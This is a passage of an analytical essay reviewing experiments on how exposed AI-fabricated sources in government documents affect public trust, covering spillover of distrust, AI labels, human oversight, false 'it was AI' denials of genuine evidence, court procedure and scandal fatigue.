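The kind of error might matter too. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, so they take a failure at something easy for a person as a sign that the system is bad at everything. Citing a book that doesn't exist would be such a failure, since most people would find it easy to avoid. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found no clear sign of this when 577 people used AI to draw diagrams.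 They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

### The comparison these studies lack

Every group in Longoni and colleagues' studies read about a failure, including the "control" groups in the study of different contractors, whose version left out only the description of the algorithms. So the studies can't show how much the news changed anyone's expectations.

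The published averages don't show whether the algorithm's error spread further than the person's, because that depends on how people who had read nothing would have rated Kentucky's algorithm and its human official. If they would have rated the algorithm at 4.5 and the official at 4.0, the Arkansas story raised those ratings by 0.82 and 0.84 points, and the algorithm's error spread no further than the person's. If they would have rated both at 4.0, the story raised the algorithm's rating by 1.32 points, over 50% more than it raised the official's.

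In several studies, the researchers tried to address this problem by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong. But that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still believe that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

The study of different contractors is better evidence of real transfer. Learning that the systems differed lowered the rating of the second algorithm by 0.64 points and left the rating of the second person almost unchanged. If participants had simply expected algorithms to be unreliable, this information should not have reassured them much. Longoni and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people have no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser until they learn how well each performs. Some transfer therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Dai and colleagues also compared AI errors with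 human errors, so earlier expectations could probably explain part of their result too.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) comes closer to the missing comparison because it tested the effect of the bad act itself. In an experiment with 720 people, an immoral act by one assistant worsened opinions of that assistant and of its whole group, whether the group was chatbots or human assistants. The researchers concluded from their two experiments that people judge AI more harshly than humans when one member of the group behaves badly. But participants judged morality, and a person can consider a chatbot harmless while doubting the sources it cites.

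### Avoiding public services

People who expect errors might avoid a service they need. In three studies, Longoni and colleagues described a failure by an algorithm or a person, then asked participants whether they would use a similar service in their own state. In the table, 1 means likely to apply and 7 means unlikely.

| Service | Participants | If it employed an algorithm | If it employed a person |
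|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Support for poor families | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The gaps range from about a quarter to half of a standard deviation. But participants were considering a service that would use an algorithm, and some may have disliked that idea before they read about any failure. In the researchers' analysis, expected errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of the differences in willingness to apply, so such dislike could explain much of the rest.

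The study of trust has the same weakness. Two hundred people read that an algorithm or a person working for a county police department had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated how far they would trust the police in Rhode Island "if it employed" an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. The gap is very large, but many people might object to an algorithm watching for child abuse even if none had ever failed at it. No one who read about the algorithm's failure rated a police department that did the work without AI, so the study can't show whether the failure harmed trust in such a department.

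How much people dislike government AI before hearing of a failure depends on how researchers describe it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people in Britain about tax, welfare and bail services run by humans or with AI, without describing any failure. Trust in government rose when the description stressed the efficiency of AI, although people felt they had less control. Trust fell sharply when the description stressed that officials couldn't understand the system, that the government couldn't easily stop using it, or that citizens couldn't challenge its decisions. Dislike of algorithms may therefore explain much of the Rhode Island result and less of the others, but settling this would require a group that read about no failure.

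### Human oversight

Telling people that a human would make the final decision removed the gap in expected errors between algorithms and people. Longoni and colleagues had 304 people read that most of Michigan's disability calculations were wrong, then rate the chance of errors in a similar system in Ohio. The rating was 5.39 if an algorithm decided alone, 4.60 if a person did, and 4.30 if an algorithm made the first calculation and a person made the final decision. The last two ratings did not differ significantly.

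This result seems encouraging for governments, but it covers human oversight only in the second state. Michigan's algorithm had failed without any mention of a person checking it. People had usually been involved throughout the preparation of the official documents exposed since 2025. Deloitte's staff reviewed the references and corrected some, and South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft AI policy. Readers who know this could reasonably ask why human oversight should work any better next time. No study has tested whether a promise of human oversight still reassures people after such oversight has failed.

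The wording may also have reassured participants more than a plainer description would. The researchers told them that the supervised system was "augmented intelligence", which would "enhance and augment" human abilities, while the unsupervised one would "replace" those abilities.

News organisations have had less success with such statements. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers saw detailed notices about how a newsroom used AI, who supervised it and who was accountable. They checked sources more often, but they trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe. The two results are compatible because everyone in the Ohio study's comparison group already knew about the AI, whereas the news readers learned of it from the notices. Oversight may reassure people who know about the AI without offsetting the trust lost by telling those who don't.

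Vague AI labels can lead people to assume that no human was involved. The Decoder reports that in two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had written the whole article. A department that used AI only to format its references might therefore lose less trust by saying exactly that.

### People may blame AI less and still expect more errors

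Other research seems to point the opposite way. Longoni and colleagues cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that a brand's reputation suffers less when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does, because people hold the algorithm less responsible. Longoni and colleagues also cite findings that algorithmic discrimination provokes less moral outrage than human discrimination. *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, similarly found in an experiment with 250 people that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were minor or serious.

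These results don't contradict algorithmic transference, because blaming someone for an error is different from expecting others to repeat it. An algorithm has no motives to condemn, so a reader may feel less anger at Arkansas and still expect Kentucky's algorithm to make the same mistake. If a careless official had made the error, she might be furious with him but assume that Kentucky's official is more careful.

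If a ministry blames AI for its invented sources, readers might therefore be less angry with the ministry but more suspicious of every office that uses AI. If it blamed its own checks instead, the damage might be more confined to the ministry. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, 299 people read about wrong benefit calculations by an algorithm, a person or a company. They rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another company. Nobody seems to have tested this with fabricated references.

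Blaming AI may not protect the ministry much either. An algorithm that calculates benefits can go wrong without any official noticing, but a chatbot's references get into a report only if an official adds them, and that official can check them first. Several courts have treated lawyers' fabricated citations as a failure to verify their work rather than an excusable fault in a tool. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. In the West Midlands case, the chief constable retired even though Copilot had invented the football match.

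Governments still receive some blame when their AI tools fail. In an experiment with 1,460 Americans, reported in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson described AI tools used in child welfare and criminal justice. Biased tools lowered ratings of the government by about a third of a standard deviation, and tools that officials couldn't explain lowered them by about a quarter. The researchers did not compare these tools with equally biased or secretive officials, who might have lowered ratings more.

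### What an AI label does without an error

AI labels can help show how much distrust comes from the use of AI alone, because readers learn that AI was involved but not that anything went wrong. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label in mid-2024 on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on an imitation BBC page. Half also saw a statement at the end of the page that ChatGPT had generated the article.

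| What people rated | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022, could be chance |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014, could be chance |

The label made people slightly more doubtful of the article and slightly less interested in its subject, but it did not make them more worried about online news in general. The sample was large enough to show that a rise of more than about 0.07 points was unlikely. The warnings about misinformation did make people doubt true statements, perhaps because the label described only one article and didn't imply that anyone had lied.

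Some of the doubt seems to have come from unfamiliarity. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation, but by only about 0.08 among those who had. About half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI in the previous few months. Many more people have used it since, so a label might now cause less doubt, unless they have also learned about AI's errors.

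Results vary on whether disclosing the use of AI changes how people judge content. PsyPost reports a study in which messages about public policies raised support for those policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Neither this increase nor the messages' perceived accuracy differed significantly between messages credited to AI, credited to a human expert or left unlabelled. People had noticed the labels, and 92% believed them. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it.

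Wang and colleagues' results suggest that openly using AI in a document need not damage trust beyond that document. But they measured general worry about online news, not belief in a second article, and their article contained no known error. Exposing fabricated content reveals both the use of AI and a serious fault, which could damage trust more than a label that only discloses the use of AI.

### Whether doubt reaches documents written by people

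In algorithmic transference, doubt about one AI system spreads to another. Participants in Longoni and colleagues' studies, except the group that judged a company, knew whether they were judging a second algorithm or a second person. Readers of a government report usually don't know whether AI helped write it, so doubt about AI could affect any report, even one written entirely by people.

Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of AI-assisted documents and 1% of others contain fabrications. After several fabrications are exposed, she raises the first figure to 15% and leaves the second at 1%. If authors always disclose truthfully whether they used AI, she has no more reason to doubt the documents written without it. If they never disclose it, and she thinks that 40% of the ministry's documents involve AI, her estimate for every document rises from 2.6% to 6.6%. By her own figures, that is too high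 for human-written documents and too low for AI-assisted ones. If she thinks that 80% involve AI, her new estimate is 12.2%.

An older experiment supports the idea that uncertainty about authorship matters. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some or all of them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), people trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Government documents now also include both human and AI writing, usually without labels.

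Readers also misjudge whether images are AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who thought they had seen an AI image rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. This difference may overstate the effect of suspicion, since people who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to think its pictures are fake. But the study shows that readers may suspect an organisation of using AI even when it has not.

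Labels can direct doubt towards AI-generated material. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), a study in Germany, found that labels on AI images in social media posts made the images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labelled images also made unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but this effect was only about a fifth as large. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 11,044 people, but labels on images also made people less willing to believe true claims in the accompanying posts.

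These results suggest that reliable labels on official documents could protect those written without AI, and perhaps even make them more credible. However, the benefit depends on complete labeling, because AI-generated images that are left unlabeled gain credibility too. The same could happen with documents, and officials who paste in references without opening them may be the least likely to disclose that they used AI. The two suspended South African officials had told nobody that they used ChatGPT. If labels were voluntary, readers might be more suspicious of an office that disclosed its AI use and checked every source than of one that used AI carelessly and didn't disclose it.

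## Dismissing genuine documents as AI fabrications

When readers can't tell whether AI wrote a document, anyone it embarrasses can exploit that uncertainty by calling it fake. A minister, for example, can say that a chatbot wrote a genuine leaked memo. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, writing about deepfakes, called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". They argued that a guilty person can deny genuine evidence more believably once people know that convincing fakes exist.

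Public figures dismissed genuine evidence as fake before they could blame AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes an American mayor, Jim Fouts, who called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, tried to discredit a report by Amnesty International by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Forging a long official document took some skill then, but a language model can now write one in minutes, which makes the excuse more plausible for documents too.

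### How common fakes seem to be

A denial should be more convincing if people think fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a probability calculation. Suppose people accused of wrongdoing always deny a fake document and deny a genuine one half the time. If 10 of 1,000 such documents are fake, the accused will deny those 10 and 495 of the genuine ones, so a denial should raise the probability that a document is fake from 1% to 10/505, or about 2%. If 100 are fake, the accused will deny those 100 and 450 of the genuine ones, so a denial should raise the probability from 10% to 100/550, or about 18%.

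More generally, let q be the share of such documents that a reader believes are fake, and r the chance that the accused would deny a genuine one. After a denial, the probability that the document is fake is

q / (q + (1 − q)r).

| Chance of denying a genuine document | If the reader thinks 1% are fake | If the reader thinks 10% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

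A denial helps someone with a reputation for honesty the most. When someone denies everything, readers learn nothing from the denial, but that person still benefits a little if fakes seem common, because readers already think there is a 10% chance that the document is fake.

What matters here is how common readers believe fakes are, so selective news coverage could raise q even when the true rate is low.

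The exposures since 2025 should make some denials more plausible than others. South Africa's government did issue its draft AI policy, and only some of the sources in it were invented. The case is evidence that ministries publish invented sources, but hardly evidence that outsiders forge ministry memos. A company criticised in an inspector's report could therefore gain by claiming that AI invented the findings, while a minister who claimed that a leaked memo was forged should gain much less. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make this distinction, and a headline about "AI fakes in government reports" wouldn't help them make it.

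The company also takes a bigger risk than the minister, because anyone can look up the sources in the inspector's report. If they exist and support the findings, the company has told an obvious lie. Checking who wrote a memo usually requires email records or a witness, which the minister may be able to withhold.

Digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed since, could protect published documents. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most genuine recordings carry a signature, unsigned ones become easier to deny. The same should be true of documents. Suppose 1,000 genuine memos and 10 fakes are in circulation, all unsigned, so about 1% are fake. If officials then sign 900 of the genuine ones, 10 of the remaining 110 unsigned memos are fake, or 9%. Leaked drafts and screenshots of messages would mostly be in the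 unsigned group. A signature also doesn't show whether a document's contents are true. South Africa's government could have signed its draft policy with the invented references still in it.

### Denying a written report

Schiff and colleagues tested whether falsely denying a true story works in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. Participants read or watched a true story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some then read a false denial written by the researchers.

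The denial either appealed to general uncertainty or tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. The researchers' summary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), describes the first form as telling people that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

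Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The table shows how many standard deviations each denial raised that score compared with silence. The first and fourth experiments had the same design, and the combined figures come from the four experiments that made this comparison.

| Story and date | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
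|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 repeat | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 repeat | No significant gain | +0.14 |

These gains are modest, but a single short statement produced them. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became less hostile. Blaming opponents raised the score by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among those from the other party.

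It is less clear that the denials made people disbelieve the story. The earlier experiments asked a vague question about belief and found no significant change. In the fifth, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the words in the story. Of those who saw no denial, 44% thought so, compared with 36% of those who read the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who read the attack on opponents. This fall in belief may not be the only reason support rose, since some people may like a politician who fights back. If so, a minister could regain support by calling a memo fake without persuading many people that it was.

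The third experiment, with 2,996 people, compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could be due to chance.

This last comparison is the most relevant to whether exposed fakes help liars. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that". If mentioning misinformation adds nothing to a plain denial, the liar's dividend may be no larger than it was before people worried about fakes. But plain denials may also work better now that people know fakes exist. The experiment can't settle this, because all its participants were living with the same public awareness of fakes.

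A false denial did not lower trust in the news media compared with silence. Trust was already low, and only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. One lie about one story therefore seems to help the liar without noticeably damaging trust in the media.

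A fact-check may remove the gain in support. In part of the second experiment, some people read only the politician's appeal to uncertainty, while others also read a fact-check rejecting it. The appeal alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was barely detectable. With the fact-check, support was about the same as if the politician had stayed silent. Because the gain was so small, this is only weak evidence that fact-checks would remove a larger one.

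The results for text seem closest to what would happen with an official document, but the match is poor. The stories were transcripts of spoken remarks, and the denials called them false and misleading without blaming AI. The last two experiments took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few participants can have been thinking about language models. The remarks were fairly minor, and the politicians had left office. A denial might help a minister accused of something serious more, or it might help him less because people already had firm opinions about him.

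### Denying a genuine video

Most denials of video failed, which seems reassuring because people evidently still believed what they saw. Some of the difference between video and text may come from wording, since the politician called the video a deepfake but only called the text false. To believe the claim about the video, participants had to accept that somebody had made the effort to fake it.

A German experiment found that politicians gained a lot by calling a genuine video a deepfake, although it made the easier comparison with an apology. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people in early 2024. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either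 apologised or called the clip a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| How far the clip seemed manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| How far the clip seemed manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

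The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. But this experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, and that alone could lower ratings of competence. If a silent politician would have scored about 4.2, the whole gap came from the apology lowering ratings, not from the deepfake claim raising them.

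Grohmann and colleagues also found that people's belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap. Their result therefore does not contradict the American one. Calling a genuine video a deepfake can work better than apologizing but no better than saying nothing.

In the table, people who had just read the first politician's apology rated the clip at 4.09, almost exactly the point marked "undecided". This is worrying even without a comparison group, because they were unsure whether the video was genuine after the politician had confirmed that it was. Slurred speech may look artificial, or some people may have begun to doubt any embarrassing video by 2024.

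The deepfake claim did not significantly affect trust in the media, which averaged about 3 out of 5 in every group. The sample was large enough to detect only a fairly large change, so the American experiments are much better evidence on this point. People who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but their distrust could equally have made them suspicious of the clip.

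The participants, mostly students, had probably never heard of either politician and could not vote for them. This removed both party loyalty and the knowledge that voters would normally use to judge a denial.

### Denials outside experiments

A Sudanese politician's false claim that AI had produced a recording seems to have failed badly. In 2023, during the country's civil war, someone leaked a recording of a conversation in which Mubarak Ardol and other political figures made controversial remarks about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said on X that his enemies had made it with AI from publicly available samples of his voice. Investigators established that the recording was authentic.

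In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement that the recording was an AI fake. Of these, 91.4% rejected the claim, 2.9% were unsure and 1.9% (two replies) accepted it. Many of those who rejected it thought the recording was too complex for AI because it included private jokes, local slang and people talking over each other. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation or said he should stand by his words. A few told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

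The argument about complexity was reasonable in 2023 but weakens as voice generators improve. It would do little to show that a written document is genuine, since language models easily produce slang and office jargon. Doubts about Ardol's honesty would apply just as well to a memo, and they fit the calculation above, in which a denial is weak evidence when people expect the speaker to lie.

Replies on social media are a poor measure of public opinion. People who write them tend to be more political and outspoken than those who only read, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post. Mohamed left out replies containing profanity and had to infer people's beliefs from unprompted comments. The study also can't show whether Ardol gained anything, because nobody knows how people would have reacted if he had said nothing. In the American experiments, a denial could raise support even though many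 people still believed the story.

A second Sudanese case had a different outcome. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that the opposing force's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (known as Hemedti), was dead. They dismissed videos of him as AI-generated, although deepfake detection did not support this claim. In a later survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, only 52.6% of the 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead believed it was real. The others rejected it or were unsure.

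Ardol was defending himself, so people had an obvious reason to doubt him. The story about Hemedti came from many people at once, including well-known politicians, and the army's supporters wanted it to be true. A denial of an official document could spread in the same way if a whole political movement disliked the contents, even if the person the document embarrassed said nothing.

Well-documented false denials seem to involve recordings and photographs. No official appears to be on record calling a memo, email or report AI-made when it was later proved genuine. The closest case may be a dispute over text messages in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *White House Officials 'Didn't Believe Her Claims' as Guilfoyle Cited AI* (2026) reports that Kimberly Guilfoyle told White House officials that AI had generated messages linked to an allegation that she sought $100,000 from a donor. She then resigned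 as ambassador to Greece. The officials' disbelief does not prove the messages were genuine, so this can't count as a false denial.

False denials could be common despite the lack of confirmed cases. A false denial becomes a documented case only after somebody proves that the evidence was genuine, and by then the denial has usually failed. The most successful ones may never be discovered, so the known cases probably make the tactic look less effective than it is.

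### Burdening a court

A false claim that evidence is fabricated can help a defendant even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (Dashti, 2026) describes how this could happen in war crimes trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. The court may then have to find the original file, trace everyone who handled it and hear competing experts. Even if the judges conclude that the video is genuine, the claim has delayed the trial and cost the prosecution money, and the judges may still give the video less weight.

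Calling a genuine document an AI fabrication takes almost no effort, while disproving the claim can be slow and expensive. Prosecutors can often afford the work, but local journalists, victims and poorly funded defence teams may not be able to. Detection software does not solve the problem, because it can flag genuine recordings as fake when a phone or messaging app has compressed them.

Dashti proposes three steps for dealing with these objections:

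- The side presenting the evidence gives a basic account of where it came from and how it was kept.
- The side objecting gives a specific reason to suspect this item, such as a label that conflicts with the account of its origin. It is not enough to say that AI can fake videos.
- The judges then order as much checking as the importance of the item justifies.

The hardest part is filtering out empty objections without making defendants prove their innocence, which the court's founding treaty forbids. Under the proposal, a defendant has to explain why they suspect an item is fake but does not have to prove it. Judges also should not reject an objection as vague if the other side has the original file the defendant would need to make it specific.

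No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so these examples are hypothetical and don't show how often such claims delay trials. Courts have long experience with forged documents and altered photographs. Some legal scholars think the courts' existing tools, including cross-examination and penalties for misconduct, will mostly be enough.

The same reasoning could apply to police reports and prosecutors' filings in ordinary courts. A defendant could demand a full inquiry into a police report if it cited a judgment that nobody could find, but not just because West Midlands Police once described a football match that never happened. An earlier fabrication by the same author would arguably be specific enough too, as it was with Rudy Renfer's filings in North Carolina.

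Official documents are easier to defend than videos when their citations are disputed, because a clerk can look up the citations in an afternoon. A dispute over who wrote the document would be harder to settle.

### How an exposed fake could help a liar

Exposing fabricated content in an official document could increase the liar's dividend in two ways. It could make denials more plausible by making fakes seem more common. It could also weaken the institution that would otherwise confirm that a document is genuine.

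Suppose a newspaper publishes a leaked memo, a minister calls it an AI fake, and the department's records office then confirms that it is real. All the numbers in this example are made up. Readers think the office would confirm a genuine memo 95% of the time. They think it would wrongly confirm a fake 5% of the time before they learn that the department published invented sources, and 40% of the time afterward. As before, they expect ministers to deny all fakes and half of genuine memos. The table gives the probability that the memo is fake after both the denial and the confirmation.

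| Share of such memos that readers think are fake | Office would wrongly confirm 5% of fakes | Office would wrongly confirm 40% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 8.6% |

If readers trust the records office, the minister gains almost nothing by calling the memo fake, even if they think a tenth of such memos are. If they distrust the office, he still gains little as long as they think fakes are rare. But if they distrust the office and think a tenth of such memos are fake, they see a nearly 9% chance that this one is fake, about 80 times the chance when they trust the office and think fakes are rare. Most would still believe the memo, but that much doubt might be enough for supporters who want an excuse to dismiss it.

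No experiment appears to have tested either effect. The closest evidence on plausibility comes from the experiments in which notices about deepfakes made people doubt genuine videos, but no politician in those experiments denied anything. Schiff and colleagues found that the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, when blaming opponents worked against video for the first time. But the later experiment took place just after national elections and used a different panel of participants, and the researchers did not test whether greater awareness explained the change. Grohmann and colleagues left the effect of existing scepticism to future research.

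There is even less evidence about the institution's credibility. Schiff and colleagues deliberately removed most signs of which news organisation had reported each story, for example by cropping channel banners from the videos. Participants therefore had little to judge by except the story and the politician's statement. The fact-check shows that a third party's statement can matter, but the researchers did not vary how much participants trusted the third party.

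An institution's response to an exposure may affect its credibility in confirming documents more than the fabrication does. Carelessness about sources is weak evidence that a department's records office can't recognise its own memos. But the chief constable of West Midlands Police made a false statement about AI, and if the force had to confirm that a leaked email was genuine, the public would be relying on the same kind of assurance.

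The loss of credibility would also help some liars more than others. A company that wants to discredit an inspector's report benefits if the inspectorate has published fabrications before. A minister who wants to disown a leaked memo benefits in the same way from his own department's poor record, even if he is partly to blame for it. He would gain less if someone outside the department, such as a recipient of the memo or a parliamentary committee with a copy, could confirm that it was genuine.

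## What happens when exposures recur

Almost every experiment on trust shows people a single failure, but readers of official documents have had more than a year of news about invented sources. Later stories may affect them differently from the first.

Each new exposure could reduce trust further, by about as much as the last. Readers could instead get used to the news, paying less attention each time and forgetting earlier cases. Or the first few stories could convince them that nobody checks official documents, so they would learn nothing new from later ones.

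| What happens over the series | Trust just before the tenth exposure | Effect of the tenth exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | Much lower than at the start | About as large as the first |
| People get used to the news | Close to where it started | Small |
| News confirms a settled belief | Already low | Small |

A researcher who finds that the tenth exposure barely changes trust needs to know how high trust was beforehand to tell whether it has survived or was already gone.

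Each new exposure can have a smaller effect even if readers aren't tired of the news. The reader described by Beta(0.1, 9.9) thought that about 1% of a ministry's documents contained fabrications, but knew very little about it. Suppose he hears of ten faulty documents and no sound ones. The first raises his estimate by 9 points, from 1% to 10%. The tenth raises it by less than 3 points, to just over 50%. His reaction is much smaller by then, although he now thinks about half of the ministry's documents are faulty.

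### Scandal elections in Western Europe

The best evidence on a long series of exposures comes from elections. For *Scandal Fatigue*, Kumlin and Esaiasson (2009) read political scientists' reports on 153 parliamentary elections in 19 countries between 1977 and 2007 and noted which reports mentioned a major scandal. Elections with such scandals were rare in the late 1970s but later made up 40% to 50% of the total. The researchers then used the EU's regular opinion surveys to measure how satisfied people were with democracy in their country, usually about half a year after the vote.

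A country's first scandal election lowered satisfaction by 0.25 points on a four-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Each earlier scandal election reduced the effect of a new one by 0.09 points, so the effect disappeared after two or three. Kumlin and Esaiasson called this decline scandal fatigue.

Their estimates also suggest that when the latest election had no scandal, satisfaction was 0.09 points lower for each past scandal election in the country. The table combines these figures, with satisfaction in a country that has never had a scandal election set to zero.

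| Earlier scandal elections | Satisfaction after an election without a scandal | Satisfaction after an election with one | Effect of the new scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.25 | +0.02 |

A new scandal eventually stops lowering satisfaction, which by then is just as low without one. On these figures, fatigue means that trust had already fallen rather than recovered.

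The evidence for this reading is fairly weak. The effect of past scandals appears only when the researchers' model allows for a rise in satisfaction over time. That rise came partly from more satisfied countries, such as Sweden and Finland, joining the EU and its surveys. Countries with many scandals may also have differed from the others in ways the model leaves out. Satisfaction with democracy is also a vague measure, only indirectly related to whether people believe a government report.

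The effect depended heavily on the kind of scandal. Elections with scandals in two or more parties lowered satisfaction by 0.40 points, and this effect did not shrink as scandals accumulated. Scandals about a single politician did no measurable harm at first and later seemed to raise satisfaction, perhaps because people were glad to see a culprit caught or felt that journalists were exaggerating. These single-politician scandals account for most of the increase in scandals. The later journal version, *Scandal Fatigue?* (2011), therefore attributes fatigue to a change in the kind of scandal rather than to a change in how people react to a given kind.

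By analogy, a tenth careless reference list from one office might do little damage. But news that several departments had skipped the same check could do as much harm after many exposures as it would have at the start.

### Whether losses last and spread

Losses of trust can add up only if one lasts until the next exposure. After the Bárcenas scandal in Spain, much of the lost trust seemed to return within a few months. *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions* (van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues, 2020) found a more durable loss in the Netherlands. In February 2018, the European Commission promoted Martin Selmayr, a close ally of its president, twice in one day to make him its most senior official. The researchers had surveyed 2,153 Dutch people in January and questioned them again in March and June.

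The researchers adjusted for each person's trust in the Commission in January. In March, people who knew all about the affair rated their trust in the Commission at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 3.6 among those who had never heard of it. In June, the figures were 3.2 and 3.4, so the gap had not closed. Knowing about the affair had no significant effect on trust in the European Parliament or the Dutch parliament. If fabricated sources work in the same way, repeated exposures would wear down trust in the ministry that keeps publishing them but have little effect on trust in other institutions.

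This was only one affair, though, and people chose whether to follow it. Those with only some knowledge of it trusted the Commission slightly more (3.7) than those with none, which would be surprising if the news itself lowered trust.

The panel study by von Sikorski and colleagues also covers only one scandal, in Austria's 2017 election. It found spillover to other politicians among a candidate's best-informed supporters. But Kumlin and Esaiasson list scandals at seven Austrian elections between 1979 and 2006, and their model predicts no further effect after two or three. Evidently, a long history of scandals doesn't stop a new one from lowering some people's trust.

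Results from Latin America support this. Rivera, Seira and Jha (2024) examined more than 170 corruption scandals involving leading politicians in 17 countries and found that support for democracy fell by an average of 0.07 standard deviations after a scandal. In a field experiment in Mexico, footage of such scandals lowered support by 0.15 standard deviations, particularly when the footage implicated politicians known for opposing corruption. A scandal late in a series may still do harm if it involves someone people had thought was honest. For official documents, that could be a respected statistics office.

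Britain's parliamentary expenses scandal began in 2009, when The Daily Telegraph published leaked claims by MPs for costs such as second homes and gardening. After a review, 392 of the 646 MPs were told to repay money. Research cited in Kelly and Tilley's *Misconduct by voters' own representatives does not affect voters' generalized political trust* found that trust in politics dropped, then quickly returned to its long-run trend. That trend was already downward, so people had gone back to losing trust at the usual rate, which can easily be mistaken for recovery.

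Kelly and Tilley also compared voters across 608 constituencies. People whose own MP was more deeply involved in the scandal thought worse of that MP but did not trust politicians in general any less than other voters did. The comparison can't detect a loss of trust that was the same everywhere, which a national scandal might cause.

### Less anger is not more trust

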